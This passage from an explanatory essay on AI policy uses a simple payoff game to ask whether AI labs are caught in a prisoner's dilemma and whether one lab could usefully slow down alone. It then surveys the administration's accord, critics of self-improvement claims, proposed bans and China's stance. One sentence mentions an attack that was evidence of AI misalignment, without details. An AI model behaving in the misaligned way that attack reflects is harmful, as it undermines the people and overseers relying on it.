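| A cautious, B fast | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both fast | 2 | 10% | 1 | −1 |

If B is cautious, A can expect 4 − 0.05*L* from speed and 3 from caution. If B is fast, A can expect 2 − 0.1*L* from speed and 1 − 0.05*L* from caution. In both cases, A does better with speed if *L* is below 20 and with caution if *L* is above 20.

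At *L* = 10, both laboratories go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and many of the signatories have in mind. At *L* = 30, each laboratory does better by being cautious whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.

Whether a laboratory is trapped therefore depends on how heavily it weighs the catastrophe. A loss of 20 is nearly seven times what it gains when both laboratories are cautious. A company that counted only its shareholders' money would probably set *L* below 20 and be trapped, since shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. A chief executive who counted her own life and everyone else's should set *L* far above 20.

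### Could one laboratory simply stop?

This gives some support to Geoffrey Irving's view that the companies overstate the coordination problem and could just slow down. He told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", according to The Jerusalem Post. The companies' leaders say publicly that AI could cause an enormous catastrophe. If they mean it, their *L* is large, and on these numbers they should slow down even if nobody joins them.

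The example is generous to Irving in one respect, however. It assumes that a laboratory that slows down removes five percentage points of risk even if its rival carries on. The usual reply is that others would fill the gap. If B is fast, caution costs A a gain of 1, so it is worthwhile only if

*d* × *L* > 1,

where *d* is how much A's caution lowers the total chance of catastrophe. If *d* is five percentage points, *L* has to be above 20. If it is one point, *L* has to be above 100, and if it is zero, no value of *L* is enough. Anthropic's founders in effect believe that *d* is negative for their company, because the frontier would be more dangerous without a careful laboratory on it. Every laboratory can believe this about itself, which was Coxon's complaint.

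There are good reasons to think *d* is small. Investors would probably move their money to the laboratories that carried on. About 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and The Information puts Anthropic's computing agreements alone at up to $517 billion over eleven months. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a company that paused could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Governments might also want the remaining laboratories in their own countries to go faster.

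But *d* is probably not zero. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier. If one of them stopped, the other would have a longer lead over the next competitor, and in the racing model a longer lead lets a team take more safety precautions. However, the remaining company might simply take the other's customers and keep rushing.

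For someone who takes extinction seriously, *L* could be in the thousands, and then even a tenth of a percentage point would justify stopping. So anyone replying to Irving has to argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing or make things worse, not merely that it would achieve little.

Companies have slowed down alone. OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks and shelved a release, and neither decision ruined it. But these delays don't show that a laboratory could survive falling a year behind, and Amodei thinks greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two.

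Amodei's reasons against stopping also suggest that coordination is only part of the problem. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason involves rivals. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, he may still be right to carry on, but the race is only part of his reason for doing so.

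At *L* = 10, A gains only half a point by choosing speed over caution, whatever B does. A fine slightly above that for going fast would make both laboratories cautious and raise each one's result from 1 to 3. A laboratory that really is trapped should therefore want a rule that binds itself as well as its rivals, and it can show that it is trapped by calling for one and saying how strict it should be. Amodei's call for legal speed limits does part of this. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a careless competitor is close behind, so it now depends on such a law more than it did in 2023.

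### Those who would not slow down, and those who want a ban

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Trump's vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

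The administration has a serious case. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China might set the terms on which everyone lives with AI. More people would also die during a delay if AI would have cured diseases sooner, and Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The government has also placed some limits on the companies. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities, Fortune reported. But a national lead is worth much less if nobody can control the system that provides it, and the accord leaves that problem largely to the companies.

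Some academics reject the premise. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that AI-written code showed the technology was useful and gave no cause for concern. Both were responding to Anthropic's warning in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The attack doesn't refute them, because it was evidence of misalignment more than of self-improvement, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss as marketing.

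People who want a ban distrust pacing for the opposite reason. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Such a ban would apply to every company in the country, including those that put a low value on *L*, so executives would not have to guess what their rivals were doing.

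Drafters of a ban would need a legal test for superintelligence, which companies and researchers still define in different ways. They could use a measurable substitute, such as the amount of compute used in training, but better methods keep allowing developers to build more capable systems with the same compute. A ban in one country would also leave the problem of acting alone, because other countries could continue development.

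China's position is less clear than either side suggests. Prominent Chinese scientists have called for red lines, but the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep control in Washington. Under his plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He has strategic reasons for wanting both, but Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should slow down under an agreement designed to keep them behind.
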